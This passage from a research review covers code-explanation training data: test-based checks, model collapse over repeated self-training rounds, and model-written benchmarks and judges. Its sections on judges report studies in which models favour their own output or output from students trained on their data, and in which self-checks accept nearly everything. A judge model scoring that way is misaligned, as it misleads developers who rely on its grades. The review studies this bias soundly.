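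Kang and colleagues run each proposed test on the faulty program. If some inputs pass, the model has to narrow the input condition. If some inputs fail for a reason the model judges unrelated, it has to write a new test. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of correct tests from 51.6% of first attempts to 73.4% of those that survived. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 39.2% to 72.2%, but the process discarded many more tests, including 42 that had been correct at first.

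The system produced a test for 433 of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The input conditions were correct in 85.7% of these tests and the output conditions in 79.0%. About a quarter of the tests still had at least one wrong condition after all the automatic checks. Running a test on the faulty program can show that the test fails, but the model still has to classify the failure as the reported bug or a different one.

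Kang and colleagues then used the tests to judge proposed bug fixes. The tests rejected 105 of 245 incorrect fixes, while the better of two other systems rejected 47. For 53 of the 140 incorrect fixes that passed, the test checked only that an error message had disappeared, so any fix that silenced the error would pass. For another 51, the bug report didn't fully describe the correct behaviour. The tests also rejected 19 of 151 correct fixes.

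An executable explanation can also describe something that accompanies a bug instead of its cause. One bug report concerned `urlize` in the web framework Django. Django has two functions with this name, one of which just calls the other, and the system's explanation focused on the caller.

Kang and colleagues gave these explanations to another repair system as extra information, but didn't train a model on them. The share of the system's fixes that passed the developers' tests rose from 29.2% to 47.0%. A model had first converted the conditions into ordinary English, which brings back some of the original problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's versions were the shortest and vaguest, and their relative improvement was only about 11%, compared with 61% for GPT-5-mini. Claude's conditions were also less accurate, so the wording was only part of the reason. A developer who wanted training data could keep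 the executable conditions with the English text so that later users could at least rerun them.

### Tests written by models

Most of these checks need tests, and models often write those too. The best evidence on how well such tests work as a filter concerns generated code, not explanations. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model, usually DeepSeek-V3, write programming problems, solutions and tests. They selected sets of 70,000 solutions in various ways and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on each set, always with the same amount of other data.

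Better tests improved the student's performance. Giving the teacher a solution and some simple tests, then having it write new tests for edge cases, raised the student's average pass@1 by about 3 points compared with using simple tests alone. Tests designed to make at least one of several candidate solutions fail raised it by another point.

Gureja and colleagues also gained about 3 points by requiring solutions to pass two tests of the same kind instead of one, but scores fell when they required three or four. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of hard problems, partly because the tests for those problems were more likely to be flawed. In a separate comparison, students trained on more hard problems scored 6 points higher than students trained on more easy ones, even though the solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests.

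Human experts confirmed that the simple tests were weak. They reviewed 300 Python samples and judged 21% of the tests correct and complete and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was 0.07, barely above chance, compared with 0.77 between junior and senior experts' tests.

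Correctness still mattered when the problems stayed the same. Gureja and colleagues collected two solutions to each of about 41,000 problems, one that passed and one that failed. The passing solutions met 85% of their tests on average, and the failing ones met 5%. Students trained on the passing solutions scored 3 points higher. That gap is small given how much the solutions differed, though both students also trained on good public code. It suggests that pass@1 responds only weakly to errors in training data, so false explanations could do considerable harm without lowering it much.

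Gureja and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Guha and colleagues, who found no improvement from filtering data with model-written tests. The two results are compatible, because a filter can make the remaining solutions more accurate but remove the hard problems that student models learn most from, and these effects may cancel out.

Tests could check explanations directly. A model would turn each claim about behaviour into a test. For example, if an explanation says that a function "returns the median", the test would check that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` equals 2.5, and it would fail if the function returns 3. The model has to take the expected value from the explanation. If it runs the code or reads it too closely while writing the test, it may record 3 as the right answer, and the false explanation will pass.

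Checking explanations with tests would work only for claims that a test can express, and only for code that runs reliably on its own. Ding and colleagues left out programs that read files or keyboard input or involve randomness, because they couldn't check those runs cleanly. Much ordinary software does at least one of these things. A developer who keeps only checked explanations will therefore train the student model mostly on small, self-contained functions, which models already explain best. The remaining explanations would have to be reviewed by hand or used unchecked.

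## What happens when models train on their own output round after round

Checks before training remove only some of the false explanations. If the student model then writes the explanations for the next round, it can repeat the errors that got through and add new ones. Whether errors accumulate depends mainly on how many the checks remove each round and how much of the original human-written material stays in the training data.

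### How errors add up

The following calculation is only an illustration. Let e be the share of explanations that are wrong at the start of a round. A model trains on them and then explains the same code again. Assume that it repeats every wrong explanation and spoils a share q of the correct ones. The share of wrong explanations becomes

w = e + q(1 − e).

Without a filter, the next round starts from w. If e and q are both 5%, about 26% of explanations are wrong after five rounds (1 − 0.95 × 0.95⁵).

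Now add a filter that removes a share r of the wrong explanations and none of the correct ones. After filtering, the wrong share is

(1 − r)w / (1 − rw).

If r is greater than q, repeating these steps brings the wrong share to a fixed level:

(1 − r)q / (r(1 − q)).

With q at 5%, the wrong share levels off at 5.3% if the filter removes half of the wrong explanations, at 21% if it removes 20% of them, and at 47% if it removes 10%. If r, the share of wrong explanations the filter removes, is no greater than q, the wrong share climbs towards 100%.

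A filter that misses half of the errors looks adequate here only because the calculation keeps r constant. Real checks tend to miss the same kinds of error every time. Suppose a check always catches half of the errors, such as wrong output values, and never catches the other half, such as invented purposes. In the first round it removes 50% of the wrong explanations, as before, but the errors it misses build up in the data. By the fifth round, it removes only about 13% of the wrong explanations, and about 15% of the explanations left in the data are wrong, a share that keeps rising in later rounds.

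The calculation assumes that no error is ever repaired, which is too pessimistic because scattered errors can partly cancel out in training. It also optimistically assumes that the filter keeps every correct explanation, but real checks discard many, especially for hard code.

### How variety shrinks

A loop can lose variety even if it adds no errors. Suppose one explanation in 5,000 mentions that Python creates a function's default list only once, and each model trains on 5,000 explanations drawn from the previous model. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the first 5,000 explanations have a 37% chance of omitting this point. If they do, the next model never mentions it, and later models can't relearn it from the loop. The chance that the point has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%.

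Shumailov and colleagues made this problem, known as model collapse, widely known in work published in 2024. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) summarises their account, in which errors accumulate, the model drifts away from the original data, and rare events later disappear for good. Shumailov and colleagues found this in simple statistical models and in a language model.

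The damage can take several rounds to appear. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained language models from scratch on logical expressions, which a program can evaluate unambiguously. Training new models on their predecessors' output improved quality at first, so testing only the early rounds would have suggested that the method worked. Later rounds did harm, and adding fresh real data in each cycle slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

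Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse isn't inevitable if developers keep the original data and add the generated data to it. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* that the error on new examples can then stay bounded.

Suppose a model has to learn a single number, such as the share of functions that change their own inputs, and each batch of data adds a random error with variance s. If each round trains only on the newest batch, the errors add up, and the variance after five rounds is 5s. If each round trains on all the batches so far, then in round k the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data, so its error adds s/k² to the variance. The variance is then about 1.46s after five rounds and stays below 1.65s however many rounds follow.

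This reasoning covers only random errors. If a model misdescribes a certain pattern every time, the same error enters every batch, and averaging can't remove it. Developers also can't keep original explanations that were never written, and many functions never had one. A bound doesn't rule out lasting damage either. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist unless the generated share of the data shrinks towards zero.

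### Five rounds of training on generated code

Song, Cai and Zhao tested such loops with four open code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Their experiment concerns generated programs, not explanations. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a rule selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. The researchers compared five rules:

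- **No check:** every program goes into the training data.
- **Compiling:** Python must be able to compile the program.
- **Length and repetition:** the program must have at least 50 tokens and not repeat itself too much.
- **Perplexity:** the model writes 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter with the lowest *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the model finds a text.
- **Self-grading:** the model writes 20,000 programs and scores each by log P("good") − log P("bad"), and the top quarter stay.

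Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log P per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 10 means it was as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The last two rules are self-checks, while compiling and the limits on length and repetition are outside checks.

The table gives pass@1 before training and after five rounds, first on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+.

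| Model | Start | No check | Compiling | Length and repetition | Perplexity | Self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% / 29.4% | 7.3% / 1.9% | 7.9% / 3.4% | 6.1% / 6.9% | 6.1% / 3.2% | 10.4% / 5.8% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% / 49.2% | 10.4% / 17.2% | 8.5% / 7.4% | 9.1% / 9.8% | 8.5% / 11.4% | 12.2% / 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% / 58.2% | 4.3% / 8.2% | 9.8% / 12.7% | 8.5% / 9.8% | 8.5% / 10.1% | 12.2% / 7.1% |
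| Code Llama | 28.7% / 38.8% | 13.4% / 21.4% | 17.1% / 9.0% | 11.0% / 13.2% | 13.4% / 17.5% | 15.9% / 14.8% |

Every model ended far below its starting point under every rule. On the original HumanEval, Qwen's score fell from 45.1% to 4.9% with no check, 10.4% with the compile check and 14.6% with self-grading. Proportionally, scores fell most on harder problems. On LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems, Qwen's score fell from 23.8% to 3.3% after a single unchecked round and to zero after five.

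The outside checks that Song, Cai and Zhao tried didn't do consistently better than the self-checks, so their results don't establish their conclusion that stable loops require outside checks. Self-grading gave the highest final score on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, neither self-check was best for any model, and having no check was best for two.

These rankings are also fragile. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and the best rule beat the runner-up by only two to four. The paper describes drawing 200 programs per problem, yet every score matches a whole number of solved problems, which suggests a single attempt at each. The researchers ran each loop only once. On HumanEval+, the unchecked Qwen model led the self-graded one by 12.8% to 8.5% after round four, but trailed it by 4.3% to 12.2% after round five.

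In another test, the researchers reversed about a fifth of the compile check's decisions. The model kept 25.7% of its original HumanEval score, compared with 23.0% when the check worked properly. On MBPP it kept 4.9%, compared with 21.2%. A less accurate check is unlikely to be better for one benchmark and much worse for the other, so some of this must be chance.

Compiling is a weak check. It tests whether Python can parse the program but doesn't run it, so the faulty `median` function passes. In a sample of 500 programs from the first round with this check, 12.0% ran without an error and 76.2% stopped at an import error, which usually means a library was missing. None of the five rules tests whether a program does what the prompt asked, so this experiment can't rule out that a check with good tests would have stopped the decline.

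Much of the damage also came too early for repeated copying to explain it. With no check, three of the four models had roughly two thirds or more of their total drop in HumanEval+ score in the first round. In principle, a model has nothing to learn from a large, unfiltered sample of its own output, because it already assigns the probabilities that the training objective rewards. The early drop therefore probably reflects the training procedure. The final training losses were mostly below 0.06. If those are averages per token, the models mostly gave the tokens in their training programs an average probability of about 94% or more, which looks like memorisation. Training the same models in the same way on 5,000 human-written programs would show how much of the drop was unrelated to self-training, but the paper reports no such comparison.

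The main runs contained no fresh human data. In a side experiment, the researchers replaced 250 of the 5,000 programs in each round with fresh, verified ones. The model kept 18.0% of its starting score, compared with 24.7% when the same check was used without fresh data and 36.4% with no check. This is one run with a small share of fresh data, so it is only weak evidence against Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proposal to keep the whole original collection.

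### When a self-check stops checking

Song, Cai and Zhao also prove a theorem about how self-checks can fail. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes an output c, and a(c) the probability that the check accepts it. Among the accepted outputs, c has the probability

p(c)a(c) / Z,

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If the check accepts everything the model writes with the same probability k, then Z is also k, and the formula reduces to p(c). The accepted outputs have the same mix as the unfiltered ones, so training on them has the same expected effect.

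For example, suppose a model writes 100 explanations, 30 of them wrong, and its self-check accepts half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted explanations, 15 are wrong, so the error rate is still 30%. The check therefore counts as no filter in the calculation of accumulating errors, even though it rejects half of the explanations.

The theorem is simple arithmetic and doesn't show that real self-checks reach this point, but they plausibly could. Models tend to prefer text in their own style, so as a model's output narrows, its self-check may approve nearly everything. Song, Cai and Zhao report that self-grading scores rose while the models got worse. After five rounds, 32.0% of the programs that Qwen's self-check accepted met a loose standard for running, compared with 33.4% of programs in the unchecked loop. That standard apparently also counts programs stopped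 by a missing library. By then the self-check was not selecting for programs that ran, and it may never have done so.

The theorem doesn't quite cover this case, because self-grading always kept the best-scoring quarter. Qwen also finished with a higher HumanEval score under self-grading than under any other rule, so the selection may still have helped in another way.

The paper also gives conditions under which a model can safely stand in for an outside check. Let ε be the largest difference between their acceptance probabilities for any output, and z the smallest share of the model's output that the outside check accepts for any prompt. If ε is less than z, the two sets of accepted outputs differ by at most

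2ε / (z − ε),

where the difference is the sum of the gaps between their probabilities and can never exceed 2. If the outside check accepts half of the output and the model's acceptance probabilities are never off by more than 0.05, the limit is about 0.22. If the outside check accepts only a tenth, the limit is 2, so the result guarantees nothing. A self-check therefore needs to be most accurate on hard code, where good outputs are rare and models judge worst.

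### Ten rounds with no check

In *Chasing Shadows*, a study of common mistakes in security research, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran a longer loop, again with generated code. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on 50,000 Python samples, which they call "real data" although another code model, StarCoder2, wrote them. The trained model then wrote 50,000 new samples, the next model trained on those, and so on for ten generations. The researchers did not filter the output or keep any of the original samples in the later training data.

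Evertz and colleagues then used the first trained model to measure the perplexity of each generation's output. Both the average and the spread rose from one generation to the next. Later models wrote code that the first model would have been increasingly unlikely to write.

Evertz and colleagues take this as a sign of degradation, which is reasonable but unproven, because unusual code can still work and they didn't run any tests on it. They also state that models trained mainly on generated output "fail to generalize effectively", which perplexity alone can't establish. The result is good evidence that an unchecked loop drifts from its starting point, but much weaker evidence that the code becomes wrong.

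Researchers rarely mention the risk. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Ten of the papers described training a model on generated data, and none of the ten discussed model collapse.

### Loops that keep improving

Some training loops improve the model for several rounds. Luo and colleagues describe work by Feng and colleagues in which a model can keep learning from generated data without collapsing if a verifier selects the training data. This matches the calculation with a filter, as long as the verifier keeps catching errors.

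Luo and colleagues' own method, KITE, combines a verifier with retained data. It handles questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge instead of code. Each round has four steps:

1. KITE estimates which skills the model lacks from the pattern of its wrong answers, and the model writes new questions that need those skills.
2. While writing them, the model picks less probable words more often than usual, which makes the questions more varied.
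3. The model answers each question several times. KITE keeps questions on which its plausible answers disagree to a moderate degree, since these are neither too easy nor hopeless.
4. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, checks the answers. The original base model then trains from scratch on the human data and everything that earlier rounds have produced.

The last step restarts from the base model, so damage can carry over between rounds only through the data. In the loops by Song, Cai and Zhao, each round instead continued training the previous round's model.

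After five rounds, KITE raised Llama 3 8B's average on four benchmarks from 43.5% to 45.2%. Training on the human data alone gave 44.6%. A simpler method, in which the model wrote questions without guidance, gave 43.9% with the same retained data and the same checks on answers. The simpler method did worse than human data alone with all five models that Luo and colleagues tried, while KITE did better by 0.7 to 1.0 points. A smaller Llama model kept improving for nine rounds, though the gains shrank.

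These differences are small, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method includes some distillation because GPT-5-mini supplied knowledge from outside the loop. The results still suggest that keeping real data and checking answers can prevent collapse even when the generated data is not worth adding.

They also found that a model can get worse at some skills without the loss showing in its average score. After Llama 3 8B trained on generated mathematics problems, it improved at some skills that were already strong, such as answering questions about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra. The skill estimates depend on labels assigned by a language model, which no expert checked. If the pattern holds for code, repeated training could improve explanations of short functions while making those of multi-threaded systems worse, and a benchmark made of short functions would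 show only the improvement.

### One-step distillation and loops of explanations

Most training on generated explanations involves only one step, from teacher to student. If 5% of the teacher's explanations are wrong and the student introduces errors into 5% of the correct ones, just under 10% end up wrong, compared with 26% after five rounds in the earlier calculation. The student can also learn from a stronger model. Song, Cai and Zhao give the example of phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that scored 50.6% on HumanEval after training on text by GPT-3.5, and they distinguish this kind of training from the loops they studied.

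A single round of self-training can also work, as Jiang and colleagues found when they kept only explanations that came with working bug fixes. Collapse experiments are therefore poor evidence against distillation in general. They are more relevant when a student model's output is used to train other models, as when open models generate training data for newer ones. Even then, each new student usually starts from its own base model and also trains on a lot of human-written material.

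No published study appears to have trained models on their own explanations of code over several rounds and measured how many were wrong in each round. Song, Guo and colleagues tried a second round of generated comments in *Code Needs Comments* but gave no figures for it. *AI-Mediated Code Comment Improvement* (2025) describes training a comment-writing model on 44,500 summaries selected by a judge model, then on 400 selected by people. The training makes one pass through the two sets, with the human selections last so that they can correct the judge model's.

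Explanations might hold up better than programs in a loop, because the original code stays the same and every new model can read the real function instead of relying on the last model's account of it. The loops run by Evertz and colleagues had no comparable fixed reference. But explanations can't be compiled, so they lack even that weak check, and a false sentence can survive as long as the models keep producing it. The existing experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

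### Model-written code in public repositories

A loop can also form without anyone planning it, when model-written code becomes public and later models train on it. It is hard to establish how much public code was written by models, because the available figures measure different things.

The largest recent figures are for pull requests on GitHub. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started more than 40% of them in September 2026, up from 17% in March. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the number of these requests grew about sixfold over the same period. But pull requests vary greatly in size, and some are never accepted.

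*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. These figures cover only the companies' own code. The share in public code as a whole is probably lower, because people who build AI systems probably use AI tools more than most programmers do.

Disclosed AI use is much lower in the software that other projects depend on most. Antipov (2026), in *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз*, reports a count by the engineer Andrew Nesbitt across 5,682 such repositories. The share of commits (saved changes) with an explicit sign of AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Ten projects accounted for 40.8% of these commits over the year. A similar count by the analyst firm RedMonk found a share below 1%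 in 15 infrastructure projects. Nesbitt's figures are minimums because his method can't detect undisclosed use. He also counts each commit once, regardless of its size.

An older estimate is higher because it is meant to include undisclosed use. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and applied it to 80 million commits by 200,000 programmers. The classifier attributed 30.1% of the functions written by US contributors in December 2024 to AI. That figure depends on how well the classifier separates human code from generated code, and programming tools have changed a great deal since.

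These figures all cover new contributions. Public code as a whole includes decades of human work, so the generated share of it must be smaller. It is therefore closer to the case where generated data accumulates alongside the original data than to the loops that discard all older data. The generated code also comes from many different models, and people test and correct some of it. Developers who want human-written code can use older copies of a repository, although these won't cover newer languages and libraries.

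Descriptions of code may be changing faster than the code itself. Gruber (2026) quotes an analysis by Louis Abraham, who sorted pull request descriptions into eight styles by wording. One style, which Gruber associates with Claude, rose from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Wording can't prove who wrote a description, and people may also have picked up the style. But the rise is a direct sign that explanations are becoming less varied, and these descriptions can become training data. Tests may catch faulty code before it enters a repository, but they don't check its description.

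Developers could try to remove generated text before training. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Drayson and colleagues that detecting machine-written text can reduce collapse. Gruber reports that Anthropic plans to mark Claude's text with SynthID-Text, a Google watermarking method. These watermarks subtly change which words a model picks when several would do, so they are easier to detect in a long description than in a one-line comment, where the model has few choices.

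## Test sets written by models and graded by models

A test of code explanation can become circular when a model chooses or writes the test items, supplies the reference explanations, or grades the answers.

### Items that a model chooses or writes

A test can overstate a student model's accuracy by including too few of the cases the student gets wrong. Suppose a student correctly explains 95% of ordinary functions but only 40% of functions with side effects. If 30% of functions in real code have side effects, the student is right 78.5% of the time. If its teacher model also tends to miss side effects, and writes a test in which only 5% of functions have them, the same student scores about 92%. This score would be misleading even if every reference and every grade were correct.

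*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain on their own tests, using questions in mathematics and language understanding, not code. Seven models each wrote a benchmark, and all seven took every benchmark. Since some benchmarks were harder than others, the researchers divided each model's score on its own benchmark by the seven models' average score on it. They then subtracted the same ratio for a human-written benchmark. The difference averaged 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. A model with an average score on the human-written mathematics benchmark would therefore score about 10% above average on its own.

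To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the benchmark at a time:

| What came from the model being tested | Gain in mathematics | Gain in language |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the answer key to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key mattered most, because a model tends to make the same mistake when it writes the key and when it takes the test. The effects overlap, so their sum is more than the total. For the second row, OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the questions instead of people, so that row is less certain.

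Wording had little effect here, but these questions have short answers that are either right or wrong. An explanation of code is prose, so style could matter much more. The choice of items is easier to fix, because the developer can draw functions at random from real repositories so that no model decides what the test covers.

### Reference explanations

As in the `median` example, a wrong reference can rank a worse student above a better one. Suppose 10% of the references contain the teacher's mistakes. A student that reads every function correctly scores 90%, while one that copies the teacher exactly scores 100%, although only 90% of its explanations are true. Su and McMillan's scoring has this weakness because it measures similarity to GPT-3.5's summaries.

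Using programmers' comments as references avoids the teacher's errors, but the comments are often poor. In *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Sun, Miao and colleagues, 2024), 15 volunteers with programming experience rated summaries of 150 functions on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who or what wrote each one. The original comments averaged 3.19 for Java, 3.56 for Python and 3.05 for C. GPT-4's summaries averaged 4.17, 4.06 and 4.25.

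Word overlap with developers' comments is a poor measure of a summary's quality. BLEU, a common score, counts the words and short phrases that a summary shares with the developer's comment. Of the four models that Sun and colleagues tested, StarChat-β had the highest BLEU score and the lowest human rating in all three programming languages. For Java, its BLEU score was twice GPT-4's (19.0 against 9.5), but people rated its summaries a full point lower. *Automatic Code Summarization via ChatGPT* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested ChatGPT on 14,918 Python functions and found that it scored lower on BLEU than much smaller and older models. ChatGPT's comments were longer than the developers' own, even when the prompt asked for short ones, which probably explains part of the gap.

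A judge model can grade an explanation without a reference by comparing it with the code. This avoids bad references, but the judge can still misread the code in the same way as the student. If both mistake the faulty `median` function for a correct one, the judge will accept the explanation "returns the median".

### Judges and their own output

The best-known early evidence that model judges prefer their own output comes from news summaries. For *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. All three chose their own summaries more often than the other judges chose those same summaries. GPT-4 could pick out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy. When fine-tuning changed this ability in GPT-3.5 and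 Llama 2, their preference for their own summaries rose and fell with it.

The order of the two summaries also affected the judges' choices. Swapping it reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so Llama 2 was mostly responding to position. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders to remove this effect. They had less control over differences in quality, and a good model may prefer its own summaries because they are better.

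In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, including short Python programs, to account for answer quality. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Judges that were better at programming preferred their own programs more often, usually with good reason. When only one answer to a programming or factual question was right and the two largest judges chose their own, they were correct 81% to 89% of the time. But when a large judge's own program was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Having the judges reason at length before deciding made this error less frequent.

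Even those figures can exaggerate self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem is also bad at recognising the solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge preferred that answer to the right one. If a judge chooses its own wrong answer 60% of the time and another model's wrong answer 55% of the time, only 5 percentage points are self-preference.

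The researchers applied the control to four earlier studies, including the news summaries and the programming tasks. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

Larger judges still showed self-preference after the correction. On a set of general requests, the corrected self-preference of Qwen2.5 models was about zero at 0.5 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Part of this could be a difference in quality, because the replacement answer only had to lose the same comparison, and a strong model's losing answer may be better than the losing answers that replaced it.

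Work on newer models also finds that quality explains most of the raw preference judges show for their own selections. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections the largest raw advantage of ten judges, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. The average preference was near zero after the analysis adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good from bad. However, the judges varied a good deal, so this average doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased. *Play Favorites* (2025) proposes testing a judge by comparing its scores for its own output with an independent judge's, after adjusting for how strict each judge is in general.

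### Judges and students trained on their data

Developers often use the strongest available model to write the training data and later to grade the student. The judge then grades output from a model that learned to write like it, rather than its own output. Li, Sun and colleagues call the resulting bias *preference leakage* and measured it in *Preference Leakage* (2025) on general chat requests, some of them about programming.

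GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests. Researchers trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the three teacher models judge the students against each other. For each pair of teachers, they calculated the percentage by which a student's win rate according to its own teacher exceeded the average of the win rates both teachers gave it. If GPT-4o has its student winning 60% of the time and Gemini has the same student winning 40%, the average is 50%, and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The *preference leakage score* is the mean percentage excess for the two students.

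With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero.

Li and colleagues then varied the connection between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students:

| Connection | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
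| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote the data (GPT-4o data, GPT-4 Turbo judge) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote the data (GPT-4o data, GPT-3.5 Turbo judge) | 2.8% |

The setup in the second row resembles that of an open model that learned from a commercial one and then wrote training data for others. The intermediate model hardly weakened the effect, so a developer can have this problem even if they never used the judge to generate data.

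About half of the bias in the GPT-Gemini pair came from writing style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the preference leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so asking a judge whether it recognises a student does not test for preference leakage. A small trained classifier, however, could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. The score also grew with the share of the teacher's data in the training mix, with no safe threshold. It was higher for programming and writing than for mathematics, where answers are right or wrong.

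The score compares two judges with each other, not with people, so it can't show which of them is biased. It also misses any preference they share. The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither favours its own student, or that both give high scores to the same kind of answer. For explanations of code, either judge could give a student a higher score for a familiar tone and layout, even if its account of the function is no more accurate.

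### How well judges agree with programmers

Studies of judge models on code summaries disagree, mostly because they asked their human raters for different things. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) collected 1,163 summaries of 198 Java and Python functions, written by five models and the original developers. Nine people with relevant experience rated them, with three people rating each summary. When judging whether a summary had the right content, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median human rating at 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, where 0 is chance. The human raters agreed with one another at 0.81 and 0.69. Smaller judges were unreliable. GPT-3.5's agreement stayed below 0.2, and two of the CodeLlama models gave nearly every summary a 4.

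The average content ratings for Java show that a judge can be too generous and still get the order nearly right:

| Who or what wrote the summaries | Human rating | GPT-4-turbo's rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 4.68 | 4.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.11 | 4.51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 3.68 | 3.81 |
| Original developers | 2.97 | 3.26 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.88 | 3.51 |

GPT-4-turbo overrated every group, but its ranking differed from the human one only in the order of the last two. Crupi and colleagues conclude that it had no bias towards its own summaries, which it overrated by just 0.13. However, people had rated those summaries 4.68 out of 5, so GPT-4-turbo could not have overrated them by more than 0.32, and the test could hardly have detected a strong self-preference.

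The experiment by Sun and colleagues gives some independent support, since both GPT-4 and the volunteers rated GPT-3.5's Python summaries above GPT-4's. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the volunteers' mostly at between 0.28 and 0.65, better overall than any other automatic score. The review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) lists another study with correlations from 0.590 to 0.839.

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. On 150 code summaries, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at only 0.25 with human ratings, while ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, reached 0.48. But the human raters saw the reference summary next to each answer and the judge models did not, so the human ratings may partly reflect similarity to the reference, which ROUGE-L also measures. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the judge models failed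 to mark down the many answers that narrated the code step by step instead of summarising it. Such narration is a fault when the reader wants a one-line comment, but it could be an advantage in training data meant to teach how code works.

High agreement on summaries doesn't show that a judge catches false statements. Crupi and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo decide whether generated functions met their descriptions, and it accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests. It rejected at least 88% of functions with a planted bug, but also 21% of Java functions and 36% of Python functions after harmless rewrites. Judging whether an explanation is true requires the same comparison between code and description. A rating of overall content can be about right on average even if the judge misses that a function keeps the last event for each `id`, not the first.

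Judges may also reward explanations that don't help anyone understand the code. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), language models turned small logic programs into plain-English advice on finding faults in electrical circuits. Three judge models rated the results above handwritten templates that had helped people in earlier studies. In a trial, people who read the generated explanations did no better than people who studied examples on their own, while short expert-written explanations helped the participants who started out strongest. Some highly rated explanations also ignored the circuit's structure, which the researchers call a critical error. They noticed it only because they read the best-rated explanations themselves before the trial. Two of the three judges had also written explanations, and the trial was exploratory, but unlike the rating studies,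 it measured what people could do afterwards.

### When a ranking is enough

As with a filter, let p be the share of a student's explanations that are true, and a and b the shares of true and false ones that the judge accepts. The judge's acceptance rate is

b + p(a − b).

If the judge accepts true explanations at a higher rate (a) than false ones (b), and both rates are the same for every student, a higher overall acceptance rate always means a better student. Suppose a is 99% and b is 50%. A student that is right 80% of the time gets an acceptance rate of 89.2%, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 84.3%. Both figures overstate the students' accuracy, but the order is correct. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 5, so the test needs more items to detect it reliably.

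The judge can rank the students in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose the weaker student learned from the judge, and the judge accepts 70% of that student's false explanations because they sound right. The weaker student then scores 90.3%, higher than the stronger student.

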